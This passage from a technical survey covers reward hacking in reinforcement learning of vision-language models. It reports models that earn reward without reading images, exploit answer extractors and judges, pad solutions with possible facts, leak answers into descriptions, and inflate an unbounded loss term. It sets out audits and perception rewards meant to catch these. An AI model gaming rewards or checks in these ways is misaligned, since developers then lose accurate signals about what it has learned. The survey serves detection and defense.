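Before training, the model's accuracy on the new plots was 42.5%. The gray-canvas run therefore increased its total reward without improving this skill. In the three runs for which the researchers list both rewards, the format reward reached almost exactly 1 while accuracy averaged 2% to 4% over the last 12 steps. The small rise in accuracy probably came from the model guessing coordinates that are sometimes correct.

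Recording the two rewards separately reveals this immediately, but not the problem with captions, where both rewards are nearly perfect even though the model has learned much less about reading plots.

It also helps to log the share of groups whose rollouts differ in accuracy. At the first step of the gray-canvas runs, only 2% to 5% of groups for coordinate questions contained both right and wrong answers, but 61% to 64% differed in reward, so format was causing most of the updates. With real images, 58% to 67% of these groups contained both right and wrong answers.

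A flat reward can be misleading too. With real images, the total reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on new plots kept improving through step 75. Stopping training when the reward levelled off would have missed much of the gain.

### Does the model need the image?

Ye and colleagues check their training data before reinforcement learning begins. The starting model answers each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. For question i, the benefit of the image is:

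Δq_i = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image

If the model is right in 10 of 16 attempts with the image and 9 of 16 without it, the image raises accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, and the model can usually earn the accuracy reward from the text or by guessing. If it is right in 10 of 16 attempts with the image and none without it, the image raises accuracy by 62.5 points.

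The check also shows whether the model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question, which GRPO needs. In the plot data, 92.9% of questions met this condition and had a positive image benefit. Of 46,080 answers without the image, only 133 were right.

Sixteen attempts give only a rough result for a single question. A model that guesses the answer correctly 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being wrong in all 16. The average over thousands of questions is much more reliable, so the method is better for comparing data sets than for judging individual questions.

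On average, including the image raised accuracy by 24.9 points on the plot questions and 12.6 points on questions from ViRL39K, an ordinary RLVR data set. Training on ViRL39K alone left accuracy on the most crowded plots nearly unchanged (−1.0 point). Replacing a third of the data with plot questions raised that accuracy by 27.5 points, and using only plot questions raised it by 33.0. These were single runs, and the test closely resembled the plot data, so they don't prove that the accuracy gain from images predicts what a model will learn from other data.

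After training, developers can test the model with the images hidden. *ProSR* (2026) replaces each image with a blank one of the same size, then measures the share of answers that are right and the share that stay the same. Counting unchanged answers also catches wrong guesses. A model that always says there are two chairs may rarely be right, but its answer won't change when the image is blank. As with shuffled options, the share of unchanged answers needs a baseline, since random guesses sometimes repeat by chance.

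Blanking the test images doesn't show whether an improvement came from learning from images in training. In Ye and colleagues' geometry experiments, the 3-billion-parameter VLM trained on gray canvases gained 12.5 points with the test images but only 1.4 without them. Its improvement depended on the test images, although it had learned nothing from images in training.

Better formatting doesn't explain this gain. On questions for which the untrained model had already given an answer that the extractor could find, training on gray canvases still produced about half of the gain from training on real images.

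*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports improvement after training the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same geometry data set with blank images. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with physics problems. They attribute the gains to clues in the remaining text and regularities in the data, based on further runs in which they deleted text or hid only some of the images.

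Xiang and colleagues also offer a test of whether a model uses a diagram as well as it uses words. They prepared 1,000 physics problems in four versions, moving first the structure, then the labels and finally the whole question from text into an image. Average accuracy across 15 models fell from 49.2% with text alone to 35.8% with everything in the image, and the largest drop came when the labels moved into the diagram. If training raises accuracy on both the text-only and image-only versions but leaves the gap between them unchanged, the model has probably improved at physics more than at reading diagrams. Training without images raised accuracy on problems with images but didn't reliably narrow the gap.

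Rewarding a model for right answers can still teach it perception, as it often did in Chung and colleagues' geometry tests, so developers have to measure perception separately.

### Auditing a training run

The following tests, which combine these methods with ones from earlier experiments, cover the main exploits:

| Test | What to count | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, sample 16 answers per question with the image and 16 without | Right answers without the image, compared with chance | Questions that the model can guess or answer from the text |
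| Record accuracy and format rewards separately | Groups that differ only in format | Updates that mainly reward formatting |
| Give the model new questions from the training source | The gap between reward on training questions and reward on new ones | Overfitting |
| Have an oracle judge check answers that the verifier accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | Exploits of the extractor or verifier |
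| Compare right answers' reasoning with the image and a full solution | Misreadings, and reasoning that supports another answer | False positives |
| Shuffle the options | Answers that keep the same letter but change in content | A preference for certain letters |
| Replace the image with one that changes the right answer | Answers that stay the same | Answers based on the text or on habit |
| Repeat a short training run with gray images | The share of the improvement that remains | Gains that didn't come from looking at images |

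The developer should set aside the test questions before training and use the same ones at every checkpoint, including the starting model. A few hundred are enough to find a common exploit. If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The developer could then detect a later rise to 15%, but not to 7%.

The developer can check whether a rising reward reflects more right answers by multiplying the share of answers that the verifier accepts by the share of those that the oracle judge confirms. If the product doesn't rise with the reward, the developer can read the newly accepted wrong answers for a repeated phrase or layout, which would point to the exploit. The developer can also compare responses to the same questions before and after training, and count how many went from sound to flawed and how many from flawed to sound.

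The oracle judge must be a different model from any judge that supplies the reward, and people should check some of the responses it accepts as well as some it rejects. The oracle judge's mistakes largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same throughout training, but not if the trained model adopts a style that the judge favours.

Swapping images is a stricter test than blanking them, because a blank image is unusual and may make a model refuse or give a default answer. In Ye and colleagues' paired plots, the two right answers differ, so a model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer scores zero. Programs can easily make such pairs for plots and geometry diagrams, but for photographs someone has to find or edit a second image and confirm the new answer.

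The gray-image run takes the most compute of these tests because it repeats part of the training. Thirty steps were enough to show a clear difference on the plots, but a longer run may be needed when learning is slower. Most developers could run it only when they want to claim that training improved perception, and run the other tests at every checkpoint.

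## Does rewarding correct perception close the loophole?

A perception reward changes what the model is rewarded for, whereas an audit can only reveal that a model earns reward without reading its images. On the triangle problem, the model would earn some reward for reading 50° at A and 60° at B, as well as for answering 70. A correct reading would then earn reward even if the subtraction went wrong, and a lucky 70 after a misreading would earn less than a 70 based on correct readings.

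Rewarding correct perception is difficult because most data sets record the right answer but not what the image shows. Researchers have instead used facts taken from a stronger model's solution, short questions about the image, a description used in place of the image, or the change in the model's predictions when part of the image is hidden. The signal can enter training as extra reward, a gate, a loss term or a separate advantage. There is evidence that most of these methods raise accuracy, but much less that they reduce false positives. A model can become more accurate while still earning reward when it misreads images.

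### Paying for each fact in the solution

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, first tested whether ordinary training, with rewards only for accuracy and format, improves perception. They trained two 7-billion-parameter VLMs this way on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Human annotators then read the solutions each model gave to 50 MathVista problems before and after training, and recorded a perception error if a solution misdescribed something essential for reaching the right answer.

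Qwen2-VL read the image correctly on 19 problems before training and 23 after it. Qwen2.5-VL went from 22 to 24. The researchers applied McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where a model's result changed after training. Qwen2-VL improved on five and got worse on one (p = 0.22), and Qwen2.5-VL improved on four and got worse on two (p = 0.69).

Neither change is statistically significant, but the test had little chance of detecting an effect. With six changed problems, p falls below 0.05 only if all six change in the same direction. The result is compatible with both no improvement and a fairly large one, so it doesn't contradict the gains in perception that Chung and colleagues found with MathLens.

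The same annotations also give something rarer, a human count of right answers with an essential misreading:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4 of 19 right answers | 5 of 28 right answers |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11 of 30 right answers | 15 of 38 right answers |

After training, 39% of Qwen2.5-VL's right answers contained such a misreading, whereas ContextRL's judge flagged about 15% of right answers for any kind of flaw. The true rate could be much lower, because the margin of error is about 15 percentage points and the share for Qwen2-VL was only 18%. Still, training on answers hadn't removed the problem.

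To build a perception reward, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the training problems and kept the solutions with right answers. A text-only model extracted short facts from them, such as "GE = 10". When the researchers checked 100 samples by hand, 96 contained no perception errors. During training, a text-only judge with 32 billion parameters looks for each fact in the VLM's solution:

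R = α × format + β × accuracy + γ × (facts found / facts listed) + repetition penalty

The main experiment set γ to 0.7. Suppose that accuracy has a weight of 1, every rollout has the right format and none is repetitive. If the listed facts are the two marked angles, the eight triangle rollouts get these advantages:

| Rollout | Accuracy only | With the perception score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 50°, answers 70 | +1.73 | +2.01 |
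| Reads 40°, answers 70 after a slip | +1.73 | +1.31 |
| Reads 50°, answers 80 after a slip | −0.58 | +0.02 |
| Reads 40°, answers 80 (five rollouts) | −0.58 | −0.67 |

Training no longer discourages the correct reading in the third row, but it still reinforces the misreading in the second row because the reward for a right answer is larger than the reward lost for the missing fact.

Trained on 1,442 problems with a perception score and a repetition penalty, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 53.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.6% after plain GRPO. A version with the repetition penalty but no perception score averaged 51.7%, so the perception score accounts for only a little over half of the 2.4-point gain. On the version of MathVerse that puts the whole question in the image, accuracy was 50.1% with both additions, up from 47.1% with plain GRPO.

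The annotators also checked this model on the same 50 problems. It read the image better than the original model on ten and worse on two (p = 0.04), which implies 30 correct readings. That is six more than after accuracy-only training, a promising but small difference that the researchers didn't test directly. They also don't report how many of this model's right answers still contained a misreading, which would show whether the loophole had narrowed.

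### Asking short questions about the image

Finding facts in a long solution requires a judge model. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by questioning the VLM directly. Its method, PEARL, uses GPT-4.1 to write a checklist of short questions for each training problem, such as "What angle is marked at A?" A simple rule can grade the answers. The VLM answers the whole checklist five times, each time in a single response.

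The average share of right answers, P, controls how much the model learns from the main problem. If P is zero, training skips the main problem's rollouts. Otherwise, PEARL scales their advantages:

new advantage = old advantage × min(P, 0.5)

The checklist responses also have their own GRPO objective, which PEARL adds to the main one with a weight of 0.1.

This gate is loose because it closes only if every answer in all five responses is wrong. With three questions and a 20% chance of answering each correctly, it would stay open about 96% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. The cap at 0.5 also means that a problem counts as much when the model gets half of its checklist right as when it gets all of it right.

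A more basic limitation is that all rollouts for a problem share the same P. If P is 0.3 for the triangle, the advantages of the lucky rollout and the sound one both shrink from +1.73 to +0.52. PEARL gives less weight to images that the model reads badly, where lucky answers are probably more common, but it can't distinguish a lucky answer from a sound one to the same problem.

Trained on ViRL39K, a 3-billion-parameter VLM averaged 39.8% on six benchmarks of mathematics and logic, compared with 34.8% after plain GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter VLM averaged 47.9%, compared with 44.2%. Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method to the larger model one step at a time:

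| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 44.2% |
| Checklist reward added | 45.8% |
| Drift penalty removed and question filter changed | 46.7% |
| Gate and scaling added | 47.9% |

The gate and scaling therefore account for about a third of the gain, and changes mostly unrelated to perception account for another quarter. DAPO, which averaged 45.1%, is a fairer baseline because it also has no drift penalty and filters its questions.

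Training on checklists alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Geometry3K from 40.1% to 42.4%, nearly as much as training on the actual problems, which raised it to 43.0%. More detailed checklists, which GPT-4.1 wrote from a full description of the image, gave worse results than the ordinary ones (45.5% compared with 47.9% on ViRL39K). Checklist questions seem to help most when they are about details needed to solve the problem.

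Zhang and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes on We-Math. Perception errors hardly changed after GRPO but fell after PEARL. This is evidence of better perception, but the analysis covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure false positives.

### Making the description stand in for the image

Li and colleagues turn their test for language shortcuts into a training signal. In Vision-SR1, the VLM attempts each question a second time, with its own description in place of the image:

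visual reward = 1 if the second answer is right, otherwise 0

Both attempts also earn a format reward, and the method computes advantages separately for each. It needs no separate judge because the VLM tests its own descriptions, but it lengthened a 20-step run of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 10.5 hours to 13.

Li and colleagues trained three VLMs on about 47,000 questions and compared them on seven benchmarks with models given answer-only training on the same data. Average accuracy rose from 47.1% to 48.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 50.7% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 46.0% to 49.5% for MiMo-VL-7B.

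As a measure of false positives, they compared how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a right answer after an insufficient description, as a share of all responses:

| Benchmark | Without the visual reward | With the visual reward |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| HallusionBench | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| MATH-Vision | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| MMMU | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MMMU-Pro | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| RealWorldQA | 10.8% | 13.4% |
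| VisNumBench | 3.9% | 4.2% |

The paper reports that the average fell from 10.1% to 9.8%, but the simple average of these figures is 8.7% in both columns. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the reported average fell from 10.4% to 9.4%. Accuracy improved by one or two points, while the measured false-positive rate changed little.

One reason may be how the visual reward enters the update. In the paper's loss formula, this reward applies to the tokens of the second attempt, which takes the description as input. If implemented as written, the loss would train the model more to answer from descriptions than to write better ones.

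### Rewarding dependence on the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, use no reference facts at all. Their method, PAPO, hides a large part of the image, for example 60% of it, and recalculates the probability of the solution that the model has already written:

r = probability with the full image / probability with the masked image

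If the solution relied on the image, masking should make it less likely, so r should be high. PAPO adds a term for this to the GRPO objective:

J = J_GRPO + γ(r − log r − 1) − η₁H_full − η₂H_masked

The new term is zero when masking changes nothing (r = 1) and about 1.6 when r = 4. H_full and H_masked are the entropies (uncertainty) of the model's predictions with the full and masked images, and the last two terms keep them low.

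PAPO encourages the model to depend on the image, but not necessarily to read it correctly. A rollout that misreads 50° as 40° may depend on the diagram as much as one that reads it correctly. The term that does this applies to right and wrong answers alike, so only the accuracy reward favours the correct reading.

PAPO grew out of an analysis of 200 wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter VLM trained with plain GRPO. The researchers attributed 67% of them to perception. PAPO reduced the number of perception errors by 30.5%, again measured on wrong answers.

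On eight benchmarks, with a vision-centric part of MathVerse counted separately, PAPO raised average accuracy over plain GRPO from 47.9% to 49.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-VL-2B improved from 46.8% to 49.3%. About three fifths of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The largest improvement in the paper, a relative gain of 17.5%, was measured against a DAPO run that collapsed late in training.

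### Crediting perception separately

A rollout that reads 50° correctly and then slips in the subtraction deserves credit for one step and a penalty for the other. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* proposes a way to do this, called Modality-Aware Credit Assignment (MoCA). The VLM writes what it sees in marked blocks, separate from its reasoning. A text-only model with 14 billion parameters then tries to answer the question from those blocks. If it succeeds, the perception reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0:

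R = answer reward + 0.3 × perception reward

A = R − group mean

If the final answer is wrong, MoCA makes one more change, which affects only the tokens in the perception blocks. Their advantage becomes A + 0.2|A| if the perception passed the test and A − 0.2|A| if it failed. For the triangle, assuming that the text-only model makes no mistakes, the results are:

| Rollout | Answer reward only | MoCA, perception tokens | MoCA, reasoning tokens |
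|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 50°, answers 70 | +0.75 | +0.975 | +0.975 |
| Reads 40°, answers 70 after a slip | +0.75 | +0.675 | +0.675 |
| Reads 50°, answers 80 after a slip | −0.25 | −0.020 | −0.025 |
| Reads 40°, answers 80 (five rollouts) | −0.25 | −0.390 | −0.325 |

MoCA is much better at protecting correct perception from being penalized for bad reasoning than at preventing incorrect perception from being rewarded for a right answer. The penalty on the correct reading in the third row almost disappears, mostly because of the extra reward rather than the special rule. The misreading in the second row, which happened to lead to a right answer, keeps 90% of its original advantage.

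The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM on about 45,000 questions and tested it on nine benchmarks. With only the answer reward, it averaged 57.7%. Adding the perception reward raised the average to 58.9%, and the special rule raised it to 60.5%. Accuracy improved most on tasks that mainly require finding something in the image. On V*, which tests small details in high-resolution photographs, it rose from 79.7% to 86.6%. On MathVista, it fell from 74.4% to 73.8%. The ablation measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether false positives became less common.

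*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026) divides the credit between parts of the network instead of parts of the response. A VLM has a vision encoder that turns the image into numerical features, a projector that converts these into input for the language model, and the language model itself. Under plain GRPO, all three learn from the final answer. The paper's method, Module-Specific Policy Optimization (MSPO), trains the vision encoder only on checklist answers, and the projector and language model only on final answers.

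The model answers each checklist question 12 times, which gives 12 trials of the full checklist. A trial earns a positive reward if more than 70% of its answers are right:

S = sign × |2p − 1|

The sign is +1 or −1, and p is the estimated probability that the model's underlying accuracy on the checklist is above 70%, starting from a uniform prior. With four questions, S takes these values:

| Right answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
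|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.67 | +0.06 | +0.66 |

MSPO normalises S across the 12 trials and sets an advantage to zero if its sign is opposite to the trial's. It then multiplies the result by 0.9√(u(1 − u)), where u is the share of correct answers to the main problem. The encoder therefore learns most from problems that the model solves about half the time.

Cho and colleagues tested whether solutions with correct perception get the credit, using a 27-billion-parameter VLM to judge which solutions had read the image correctly. For each problem, they compared the share of solutions that read the image correctly with the share that received positive advantages. The correlation between the two shares was 0.43 under GRPO and 0.72 under MSPO. The average gap between them fell from 31.6 percentage points under GRPO to 26.7 under MSPO.

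Under GRPO, a rollout in a mixed group has a positive advantage exactly when its answer is right. The 0.43 therefore means that right answers only loosely track correct readings from one problem to the next. The 0.72 means that the vision encoder gets a better signal, but only at the level of whole problems, because MSPO's advantages come from separate checklist trials. The language model still learns from a solution that misreads the triangle and answers 70, without any penalty for the misreading.

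After training on Geometry3K, MSPO averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter VLM and 44.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one, each about two points above plain GRPO. A third of the smaller model's gain came from freezing the vision encoder, which raised accuracy from 35.2% to 35.9% without a perception reward. This suggests that training the encoder on final answers was slightly harmful.

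The rest depends on the settings. The researchers tried 35 combinations of values for the 70% threshold and the 0.9 multiplier, which averaged 36.2%, only slightly better than freezing the encoder. They chose their settings on a separate validation set, but the chosen combination was also the best of the 35 on the benchmarks.

Training all three parts on both signals reduced the average to 34.0%. PEARL improved despite training the whole network on both signals, but it gives the checklist a much smaller weight. When Zhang and colleagues raised that weight from 0.1 to 1, their average fell from 47.9% to 45.2%.

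On new checklists, the MSPO model gave the right answer 62.6% of the time (7,084 of 11,316), compared with 61.1% for PAPO. Cho and colleagues also report fewer conflicts between perception and answer than under GRPO on new geometry problems. The conflict count includes both right answers after a misreading and wrong answers after a correct reading, so it can fall without a drop in false positives.

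### How the methods do in rivals' experiments

Three of the papers include other methods from this group in their comparisons. The table shows the difference from plain GRPO or answer-only training for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL models, in percentage points:

| Method | Its developers' comparison | Vision-SR1 paper | PEARL paper | MSPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-R1 | +2.4 | −5.5 | Not tested | −0.7 |
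| Vision-SR1 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −2.1 | Not tested |
| PAPO | +2.9 | Not tested | +1.6 | −0.9 |
| PEARL | +3.7 | Not tested | +3.7 | Not tested |
| MoCA | +2.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| MSPO | +2.1 | Not tested | Not tested | +2.1 |

The rival papers' comparisons aren't neutral either. Li and colleagues trained the answer-only model on their own 47,000 questions but didn't retrain Perception-R1 on them. Cho and colleagues trained for only 16 updates, whereas the original Perception-R1 model went through its data 25 times. They also used 1,442 problems for Perception-R1 and 2,101 for the other methods. Vision-SR1 did better in the PEARL paper with a 3-billion-parameter model, beating GRPO by 2.4 points. But a gain of two or three points seems small enough for a different training setup to erase.

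### How a model can game the new signals

Each method replaces one unchecked step with a new check, which a model may learn to exploit:

| Method | What earns the signal | What checks it | Where it enters training | A possible exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-R1 | Listed facts in the solution | Text-only judge | Added to the reward | Padding the solution with possible facts |
| PEARL | Answers to short questions | Rule | Gate, scaling and a second objective | Guessing common values |
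| Vision-SR1 | A description that is enough to answer from | The VLM itself | Separate advantages | Putting the answer in the description |
| PAPO | Dependence on the image | The VLM's own probabilities | Term in the loss | Making predictions worse on masked images |
| MoCA | Perception blocks that are enough to answer from | Text-only model | Added reward and adjusted advantages | Putting the answer in the blocks |
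| MSPO | Answers to short questions | Rule | Advantages for the vision encoder | Reading well only when asked |

Perception-R1 rewards true facts but, unlike Faithful GRPO's grounding score, doesn't penalize false ones. A solution that says angle A is "40° or perhaps 50°" might satisfy a lenient judge. Xiao and colleagues didn't report this exact trick, but they added the repetition penalty because the perception score made solutions more repetitive and damaged the reasoning.

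The paper also describes two cases of hacking. In the first, which used a 7-billion-parameter judge, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, and the trained model scored 46.1% on MathVerse, down from its original 47.4%. In the second, a 32-billion-parameter VLM was given the image and rated how well the solution matched it. This perception reward levelled off after about 100 steps, and the accuracy reward then stayed below that of the standard version. A text-only judge with a list of facts was harder to exploit than a judge with the image but no list.

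Random judging errors did less harm. When the researchers reversed 20% of the 32-billion-parameter judge's decisions, the model averaged 51.5%, about the same as with no perception score.

The source of the facts matters too. In a sample of the facts from Geometry3K, 82% could come only from the image. In a sample from GeoQA+, another geometry data set, only 25% could, and the rest were in the question's text or followed from reasoning. A model trained on GeoQA+ could therefore earn most of its "perception" reward without improving its perception, much as models could satisfy Yao and colleagues' keyword checks without describing the image correctly.

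Vision-SR1 and MoCA are open to a simpler exploit. If the description of the triangle ends with "so the angle at C is 70°", a reader without the image can copy the answer. MoCA tells the model to use the perception blocks only for information from the image and penalises blocks longer than 800 tokens, but neither rule prevents a leak. In an example from *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, the model must identify which of four logos is missing from some slides. The perception block gives AWS as both the missing logo and the correct answer. This leak is hard to separate from legitimate perception, because the logo's absence is itself a visual fact. On the triangle problem, a developer could reject any description that states a value for angle C, since the diagram doesn't show one.

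An empty description also passes if the model can answer from the question's text alone. Running the second attempt both with and without the description would expose this, but would require more sampling.

The judge that grades final answers remains a weak point. The MoCA researchers normally use a judge that follows a fixed step-by-step procedure. When they removed the perception reward and switched to an ordinary language-model judge, the VLM learned to exploit that judge, and average accuracy fell to 55.9%.

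PAPO's loss term creates its own risk, because the model can increase r by making its solution less likely under the masked image, without reading the full image any better. A tenfold drop in the masked probability raises r from 4 to 40 and the term from about 1.6 to 35. Wang and colleagues warn that the model may "hack" this term, which has no upper limit, until its performance collapses. As a run collapsed, the model's uncertainty rose with both the full and the masked image, so they added the two entropy terms to prevent collapse.

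Short checklist answers leave little room for padding or persuasion. MSPO limits them to 64 tokens and splits the correct answers almost equally between "yes" and "no". It also excludes questions that the model could answer from the problem's text or that need extra reasoning, while PEARL allows both. Using PEARL's instructions to write the checklists lowered MSPO's average from 37.2% to 36.0%.

Even a well-written checklist covers only the facts its author included. In the circle problem, the model assumed that C was on the longer arc. A question about the 110° label wouldn't reveal this, so the checklist would have to ask which arc C is on. A description that didn't mention the arc could lead a text-only reader to make the same assumption. The model and the reader would then both answer 55° and earn the reward whenever the diagram was typical.

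## Does grading the whole solution work better than grading the answer?

A perception reward checks how a model reads the image, but not how it reasons from that reading. On the triangle problem, it can't catch the subtraction error that turns a misreading into the right answer. A grader has to read the whole solution to catch both mistakes.

Grading the whole solution gives the model more ways to influence the grader. The grader reads hundreds of words written by the model in training instead of one short answer, and any habit the grader happens to score highly can earn reward. DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards because models had found ways to hack learned rewards, so using a model as the grader brings back that risk and requires more compute.

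### Step scores that made solutions shorter

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes an early attempt to combine both kinds of grading. The researchers built URSA-8B, an 8-billion-parameter VLM, and turned a copy of it into a process reward model, which scores how likely each step of a solution is to be correct.

The scorer learned from about 1.1 million automatically labelled solutions. For most of these, URSA-8B continued the solution several times from a given step, and the step counted as sound if at least one continuation reached the right answer. For about 302,000 others, Gemini 1.5 Flash inserted a misreading of the image into a correct solution and labelled every later step as wrong. The scorer could therefore learn to spot misreadings as well as bad logic.

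The researchers first used the step scores directly, either by adding their average to the accuracy reward or by rewarding each step separately. Both versions ended with lower test accuracy than plain GRPO, and their solutions became shorter, with fewer steps. The researchers blame the scorer's training labels. Steps after a first error rarely lead to a right answer, so the scorer learned to give later steps low scores, and a model could avoid those scores by writing fewer steps.

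The scorer was still useful for comparisons. It continued to pick out the better solutions in a group, and sharp falls in its scores continued to accompany wrong answers. The final method, PS-GRPO (Process-Supervised GRPO), therefore uses only these falls. If r_j is the score of step j, the relative fall to the next step is:

fall = (r_j − r_{j+1}) / r_j

A solution is flagged if its largest fall reaches ρ, which the researchers set to 0.3. The reward is then:

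- 1 for a right answer without a flag
- 1 − γ for a right answer with a flag, which is 0.5 at the chosen setting of γ
- 0 for a wrong answer

A drop from 0.9 to 0.5 in one step triggers the flag because it is a 44% fall, but a decline from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5 doesn't, because neither drop reaches 30%. A solution that scores badly from its first step may also go unflagged, which matters for image questions because misreadings of the image often come at the start.

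The effect of a flag depends on the rest of the group. Here are the advantages in two invented groups of eight rollouts:

| Rollout | Hard question: one sound, one flagged, six wrong | Easy question: six sound, one flagged, one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no flag | +2.33 | +0.54 |
| Right, flagged | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | −0.54 | −2.33 |

PS-GRPO discourages a flagged solution only if the group's average reward is above 0.5. On hard questions, where the average is lower, it still reinforces the flagged solution, though less than a sound one. If the flagged solution is the only one in the group with the right answer, the penalty has no effect. The solution's advantage is +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.5, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

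Training URSA-8B on 15,000 questions raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 54.7% to 58.2%. The researchers report a relative gain of 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for plain GRPO on the same data, which puts the two average scores about two percentage points apart. This gap may slightly overstate the advantage, because the researchers also tried five other combinations of γ and ρ, and the one they chose did best on these benchmarks. The others averaged between 56.3% and 57.9%.

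The lowest of these averages came from setting γ to 1, which treats a flagged right answer as wrong. That average is about the same as plain GRPO's, so fully trusting the scorer removed the benefit. However, ContextRL, which the survey by Wang and colleagues lists alongside PS-GRPO as a remedy for reward hacking in VLMs, does withhold the whole reward from a right answer with flawed reasoning. Its judge has a full reference solution to compare with, which may make that much trust more reasonable.

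These results measure accuracy, not how many false positives PS-GRPO removed. Drops in score accompany wrong answers, but this is only indirect evidence that a drop also signals bad reasoning when the answer is right.

### Criteria from the model's own solutions

Another way to grade reasoning is to give a judge a rubric, which is a list of things a good solution should contain. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated a separate rubric for each problem without human annotators or a stronger VLM.

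Qwen2.5-VL-7B was first trained for one pass through ViRL39K with ordinary rewards, then used to sample eight solutions to each problem. If more than three reached the right answer, a text-only model with 120 billion parameters compared them, checked their calculations and listed the correct steps they shared. The idea is that necessary steps recur across these solutions, while mistakes that happen to lead to the right answer vary. The lists became rubrics for 26,144 of the 38,870 problems, averaging about 3.5 criteria each.

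During training, a text-only judge with 20 billion parameters checks each criterion, and the reward is:

R = λ × accuracy + (1 − λ) × (criteria met / criteria listed)

For the triangle problem, the criteria might be that angle A is 50°, that angle B is 60°, and that 180° − 50° − 60° = 70°. A rollout that misreads angle A would fail the first criterion even if its final answer was right. The judge doesn't need the image, because the criteria already contain the facts it would otherwise have to read from it.

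The method depends on the shared steps being right. If most of the successful solutions to the circle problem assumed that C was on the longer arc, that assumption could become a criterion, and the text-only model that writes the rubric couldn't check it against the diagram. The method also provides no rubric for problems the model being trained usually gets wrong. Those problems keep the ordinary answer reward, even though a right answer to them is more likely to be lucky.

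To measure the effect, the researchers used strict accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is right and matches the conclusion of the reasoning. One response from the trained model solved 2z − 15 = 7 correctly, found that 11 wasn't an option, and then claimed that the answer was 12. Strict accuracy would give no credit for this even if the answer key said 12. These are the averages over five benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

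| Training reward | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Share of right answers with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.1% | 12% |
| Answer and a judge without a rubric | 53.1% | 49.4% | 7% |
| Answer and a judge with a rubric | 55.3% | 53.2% | 4% |

The rubric raised ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points and strict accuracy by 6.2, so most of the benefit was better agreement between reasoning and answer. The judge without a rubric slightly lowered ordinary accuracy, which suggests the specific criteria mattered. Using rubrics for only 20% or 40% of the training problems produced smaller gains.

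Like other consistency checks, strict accuracy would still count the triangle rollout that reads 40° and reaches 70 after a slip as correct. The measure therefore shows that mismatches became rarer, but not that correct answers were based on better readings of the image.

The human checks are small but encouraging. Two graduate students rated 100 rubrics for relevance and correctness, giving them an average of 4.18 out of 5. The researchers also checked 100 of the strict-accuracy judge's verdicts by hand. More than 90% of the mismatches it flagged were real, and it flagged more than 85% of the real mismatches, although a sample of 100 probably contained few mismatches.

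The judge made each training step take about 40% longer, even though it checked all the criteria for a solution in a single call.

### Ranking the right answers

In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), Jia and colleagues replaced the rubric with a comparison. The answer check first removes every wrong rollout. A judge then reads all the right solutions to a question together and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. If K rollouts are right, each gets a score:

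s = (number ranked below it + half the number tied with it) / (K − 1)

The method subtracts the average score, always 0.5, from each right solution's score and adds the result to the ordinary reward of 1. A right answer therefore earns between 0.5 and 1.5, and a wrong answer earns zero. Ranking moves reward from weaker right solutions to better ones without changing the total.

Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and the judge puts A first, B and C in a tie, and D last:

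| Rollout | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1.79 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 1 | +0.89 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four wrong rollouts | None | 0 | −0.89 |

Training neither reinforces nor discourages D. If more than half of the group were right, the solution ranked last would have a negative advantage. As in PS-GRPO, the only right answer in a group gets its full reward, because the judge has nothing to compare it with.

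The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K, with the same 20-billion-parameter judge as in AutoRubric. They compared the ranking with two ways of scoring each solution separately. A 7-billion-parameter VLM judged each step as true or false and averaged the results, or the text-only judge gave the whole solution a score from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over the same five benchmarks:

| Training reward | Accuracy | Accuracy with consistent reasoning |
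|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Answer and step scores | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Answer and a score for the whole solution | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Answer and ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

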